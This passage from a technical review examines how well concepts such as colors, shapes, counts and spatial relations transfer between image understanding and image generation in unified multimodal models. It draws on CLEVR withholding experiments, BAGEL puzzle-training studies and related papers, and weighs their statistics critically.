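They also taught only new objects. "Brindolt" had no earlier meaning, but "apple" is already strongly linked to red. To change that link, an engineer could train the state for "apple" to match pictures of blue apples at a middle layer. That might change the drawing, but it might also make BAGEL recognize only blue apples as apples. It might not change the text answer, since training of this kind didn't teach BAGEL to produce a name. The experiment would be easy to run with the existing code. It would be useful to measure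 whether BAGEL draws a blue apple, whether it answers "blue" when asked in text, and whether it still recognizes a red apple in a photograph.

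## Withholding a concept from one task during pretraining

Nearly every experiment so far added or changed a fact after the model's original training had ended. That timing might explain the weak transfer. BAGEL had learned to read and draw objects long before it was taught the word "brindolt", so the later training may have attached the word to only one of two already trained systems. If timing is the problem, a concept should transfer between tasks when the model learns it while still learning both. Researchers at Meta and Oxford tested this in *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (August 2026) by training models on understanding and generation together, but removing one concept from the data for one of the two tasks.

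### Scenes without yellow

The pictures come from CLEVR, a system that renders scenes of simple solid objects from a list of their properties. The researchers extended it to eight colors and eight shapes and generated about a million scenes, each with one to seven objects. Every scene had two captions and up to three questions, such as what color the triangle is. The captions served as target outputs when the model described a picture and as prompts when it drew one.

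For each concept, such as yellow, they compared four models:

| Model | Understanding data | Drawing data |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | With yellow | With yellow |
| Understanding only | With yellow | Without yellow |
| Drawing only | Without yellow | With yellow |
| Control | Without yellow | Without yellow |

If the "understanding only" model draws yellow objects better than the control does, the concept has transferred. The withheld concepts included red and yellow, spheres and cylinders, the positions front-left and behind-right, large objects, and scenes with four or more objects. The researchers tested each concept with 100 questions and 100 drawing prompts, and a vision-language model judged the drawings.

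This setup favors transfer. By default, the study's models use one image encoder and shared attention weights for both tasks. They have separate feed-forward blocks for text and images, but not for understanding and drawing. The models were also trained on the other seven colors in both tasks, which gave them far more opportunity to connect the tasks than an edited model gets from a few examples.

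### Results by concept

The table compares each model with the control, which had no examples of the concept in either task.

| Withheld concept | Learned from understanding, tested in drawing | Learned from drawing, tested with questions |
|---|---|---|
| Color | No better | No better |
| Shape | No better | No better |
| Relation | Better | About the same |
| Size | Better | About the same |
| Count | Better | Slightly better |

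The failures on color and shape show that late training can't be the only cause of weak transfer. These models trained on both tasks at the same time and still could not draw a color they had learned only from questions and captions.

The question test was demanding, however, because the model had to produce the answer itself. For yellow, the correct answer was always "yellow", a word that had never been an answer in its understanding data. That data had trained it to answer color questions with one of seven other words. A multiple-choice test might have shown some transfer, as one did when BAGEL learned invented names through drawing.

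The researchers call color and shape low-level concepts, and relation, size and count structural ones. Another description is that a scene with four cubes puts familiar parts into a new arrangement, whereas a yellow cube requires a surface the model has never drawn. The control had also drawn those familiar parts, so the understanding data must have added something for the structural concepts, perhaps only the meaning of the words.

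For relations, the model may even have drawn the arrangement before. If a cube is front-left of a sphere, the sphere is behind-right of the cube. According to one description of the filter, the researchers checked the rendering data for color, shape, count and size. Relations aren't on that list, though an appendix suggests the researchers checked for them too. If they filtered relations by wording alone, pictures of front-left arrangements could have stayed in the drawing data under "behind-right" captions. The model would then have needed to learn only a new name for an arrangement it could already draw.

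The results also rest on few concepts and apparently one training run per condition. With 100 test items, the difference between two scores near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points, so the slight gain in counting from drawing could be due to chance.

Tests on ordinary photographs and captions showed the same difference between the two directions. When the researchers kept the amount of drawing data fixed and added understanding data, drawing improved. When they kept the understanding data fixed and added up to four times as much drawing data, understanding scores fluctuated without a clear trend.

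They also compared two models with 13.5 billion parameters, one trained on text and images from the start and the other given images only after 60% of its training. The first averaged 41.4 on understanding benchmarks and the second 40.7. On GenEval, which tests how well generated images match their prompts, the second model was marginally ahead (0.471 against 0.467). Early training with images therefore helped understanding a little, but these scores measure general ability and don't show whether individual facts carried over from one modality to the other.

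### Teaching the missing concept afterward

The researchers tested whether a concept that a model can't yet use might still make later learning easier. They took the models that had failed on a color or shape and trained them for another 2,000 steps on mixed data that included it. They gave the control the same training and tested all the models every 200 steps.

Having already drawn a color or shape clearly helped models answer questions about it. Their accuracy, averaged over the 2,000-step run, was 0.133 to 0.273 higher than the control's on a scale from 0 to 1. If accuracy jumped from 0 to 1 at a single step, a difference of 0.2 would mean that the jump came 400 steps earlier than in the control. Under this simplifying assumption, the measured differences correspond to a jump about 270 to 550 steps earlier.

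Earlier understanding did not make a color any quicker to learn in drawing, and it helped only marginally with shapes.

The control had never processed the word "yellow" or a yellow object, so some of the advantage may come from familiarity with either one rather than from a link between them. A model that had practiced drawing with shuffled color names would show how much familiarity alone contributes. The control also had to learn the concept for both tasks at once, which might have slowed it down. But it also had to do this in the other direction, and there it learned to draw colors as fast as the models that already knew them from the understanding task.

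The researchers suggest that drawing makes a model represent fine visual detail, which it can later connect to words. Ru, Lian and colleagues (2026) offer some support in *What Generation Knows*. Using 2,084 pairs of pictures that differ in one small respect, such as an object's color or position, they measured how strongly each task's representations reacted to the difference. For comparison, they made a meaningless change of the same size in the same part of the picture. In all six models they tested, including BAGEL and Janus-Pro, the generation side was more sensitive to the meaningful change.

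That can't be the whole explanation for the CLEVR result. Many unified models use a more detailed image encoder for generation than for understanding, but the default model in *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* uses the same frozen encoder for both. Any advantage from drawing must therefore have developed after the encoder, in the transformer.

### The weather on a watch face

An earlier positive result may be the same effect. In the smartwatch study, whose first version appeared in May 2025 as *Are Unified Vision-Language Models Necessary*, training models to generate images helped them recognize an attribute that was rare in the understanding data. The rare attribute was the weather in one experiment and the battery level in another. The table shows the scores on questions about the rare attribute in each experiment.

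| Image format | Rare attribute | Trained on understanding only | Trained on both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic encoder | Weather | 28.6 | 100.0 |
| Reconstruction codes | Weather | 54.3 | 97.1 |
| Semantic encoder | Battery | 70.3 | 98.0 |
| Reconstruction codes | Battery | 61.3 | 69.4 |

There are three kinds of weather, so 28.6% is no better than guessing. The battery scores are harder to interpret because they give partial credit. An answer that is 20 points off scores 80, and a model that always answered "50" would average about 75. The score of 98.0 is therefore clear evidence that drawing helped, but 69.4 doesn't show that the model could read the battery level.

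The weather still appeared in about 5% of the 60,000 questions, or 3,000 examples. In the CLEVR study, models with no such examples showed no transfer of color or shape, but they learned faster once training included them. Both results make sense if learning to draw a concept prepares a model to understand it, but the model still needs direct practice in understanding.

To find where the models trained only on understanding went wrong, the smartwatch researchers also trained a simple classifier on the representation of the weather icon just before it entered the language model. The classifier identified the weather perfectly, even for models that couldn't answer questions about it. The representation contained the information, but the language model had not learned to connect it to the right words. Drawing practice seems to have helped with this.

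### When a fact looks absent

Even if a model scores zero on the untrained side, training may therefore have made the fact quicker to learn there. GapEval could not detect this, because Wang and colleagues did not test whether learning the swapped names in text made them quicker to learn in pictures.

A developer who has taught a model a concept through pictures may need only a few text examples before the model can answer questions about it. Editing a fact in text will probably help less with drawing, because learning to understand a concept first did little to speed up learning to draw it. There is also a risk for unlearning, since a model that no longer answers questions about a subject may quickly relearn to do so if it can still draw that subject.

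These are extrapolations from basic colors and shapes in a small model. A blue apple differs because the model can already draw apples and the color blue, and only the connection is new. That could make transfer easier, as it may have for the "brindolt" armchair. But *Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?* reports that SenseNova-U1 couldn't state the jersey numbers it had learned to draw, even though it could already draw digits.

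### Skills are not single facts

Other studies test whether a skill, such as counting, transfers. Training on one side may improve a skill on the other by strengthening operations that both sides use. But practice at reading or drawing numbers doesn't teach a model that Arvenbrock wears number 10, so skills can transfer in a model whose facts do not.

Kang and colleagues found that skills transfer consistently only when the two tasks share a transformer and a visual encoder. They used this transfer to improve drawing by training models to count objects in existing pictures. Fine-tuning a model directly on pictures with the right number of objects can make its pictures look worse, because the new pictures differ from those in its original training. Their approach also worked for spatial relations and text in images. In the CLEVR study, counting and spatial relations also transferred from understanding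 to drawing.

In *OmniTaskonomy*, Ge, Qin and colleagues (2026) studied the other direction in BAGEL. They began with puzzles that a model can answer with either an image or text. In Jigsaw, BAGEL receives an image cut into shuffled pieces and either draws the restored image or lists the correct order of the pieces. In Zoom-In, it does the same with shuffled views at different magnifications.

Drawing practice reduced the number of text examples BAGEL needed. On Zoom-In, 100,000 drawing examples followed by 1,000 text examples worked about as well as 10,000 text examples alone. On Jigsaw, it took 3,000 text examples after the drawing practice to match 10,000 alone. The drawing examples therefore replaced 9,000 text examples on Zoom-In and 7,000 on Jigsaw, or one for every 11 to 14 drawing examples. This can still be worthwhile, because a program can make such puzzles from any collection of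 images.

The gains grew steadily with more drawing data only when Ge and colleagues trained BAGEL on drawing first and let that training change weights the model also uses for text answers. The gains were weaker or less stable when they froze those weights during the drawing stage or mixed the two tasks from the start.

BAGEL was also more likely to solve a Jigsaw puzzle in text if it had solved the same puzzle in a picture (88% against 64%). This doesn't show that the two answers use the same knowledge, because some puzzles are harder than others in either form.

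### Which drawing tasks help

Ge and colleagues then tested 19 drawing tasks, such as turning a photograph into a depth map or filling in a missing region. They trained a copy of BAGEL on about 50,000 examples of one task, then on 50,000 general questions and answers about images. They compared it with a copy that received only the second stage of training, testing both on 9,444 questions sorted into 25 kinds of understanding.

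| Drawing task | What improved | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Filling in missing regions | Putting parts of an image in order | 7.2 |
| Jigsaw | Putting parts of an image in order | 6.8 |
| Depth along the line of sight | Judging distances in 3D | 3.6 |
| Marking where objects are | Counting | 2.5 |
| Outlining objects and surfaces | Recognizing categories | 1.2 |

Of the 19 kinds of understanding with more than 100 questions, five improved significantly after at least one drawing task. Reading text in images and judging appearance did not improve significantly after any drawing task.

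With 19 tasks and 19 kinds of understanding, there were 361 comparisons, and about nine would show significant gains by chance. At least 35 did, all but a few of them in 3D distances, counting and ordering. But every comparison used the same baseline, so if the baseline happened to do badly at counting, many drawing tasks would have appeared to improve it.

The match between tasks may also matter less than it seems. Filling in missing regions improved ordering slightly more than Jigsaw did, and 11 of the 19 drawing tasks improved it significantly. Some of the benefit may come from drawing practice in general.

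Ge and colleagues looked for an explanation in the gradients, which show how each task would change the weights. Drawing tasks tended to help an understanding task more when the two tasks' gradients pointed in similar directions. Across seven kinds of understanding, the correlation between average gradient alignment and average gain was 0.80. With only seven points, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.10 to 0.97. The correlation across all 133 individual pairs was 0.53, but these pairs are not independent because they reuse the same 19 drawing tasks.

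A geometry experiment in *Uncovering Understanding-Generation Synergy in Native Unified Multimodal Models* better separates the effect of drawing from that of extra data. One model learned to draw and edit geometric diagrams, while another learned to describe the same diagrams and edits in words. Both also trained on solving geometry problems. On the Geometry3K test, a model without the extra data scored 59.9%, the one that described diagrams scored 63.6%, and the one that drew them scored 65.4%. On PGPS9K, another geometry test, describing was slightly better than drawing (73.9% against 73.4%). So most of the gain on Geometry3K could have come from seeing more diagrams, and a smaller part from drawing them.

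### Where the findings conflict

BAGEL doesn't fit Kang and colleagues' rule well. It has separate weights and a separate image encoder for generation, yet drawing practice improved its understanding. One reason may be that all of Ge and colleagues' drawing tasks start from an input image. Restoring a jigsaw requires BAGEL to process the pieces, so it also trains the weights used to understand images, while drawing a jersey from a text prompt doesn't. The final question-answering stage may also have brought out skills that BAGEL couldn't use after drawing practice alone.

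Sharing more of the model does not ensure transfer either. The CLEVR models shared an image encoder and attention weights across the two tasks, but color and shape did not transfer. Janus-Pro shares more weights between the tasks than BAGEL, yet Qiu and colleagues measured less transfer in Janus-Pro.

The studies' results also seem to conflict on what models learn from drawing. In the CLEVR study, drawing prepared models to learn colors and shapes but gave them almost no direct help with relations, size or count. In BAGEL, it improved counting and spatial judgments but not judgments of appearance, probably because BAGEL had already learned the common colors and shapes. The CLEVR study did not test whether drawing speeds up the later learning of relations or counting.

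A third conflict concerns the order of training. Ge and colleagues got the best results when drawing came before text answers. But in *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*, joint training did better on visual tasks than any of the six possible orders of language, understanding and drawing. Repeating some of the earlier data in each later stage narrowed the gap only slightly.

The two experiments measured different things. The Meta and Oxford researchers trained models from scratch and tested every ability at the end, so training in stages scored worse if a model forgot anything along the way. Ge and colleagues started with a finished model and mainly wanted to improve its text answers, which they trained last. An engineer who adds a fact to a released model also starts with a finished model, but usually needs both the answers and the pictures to be right afterward.
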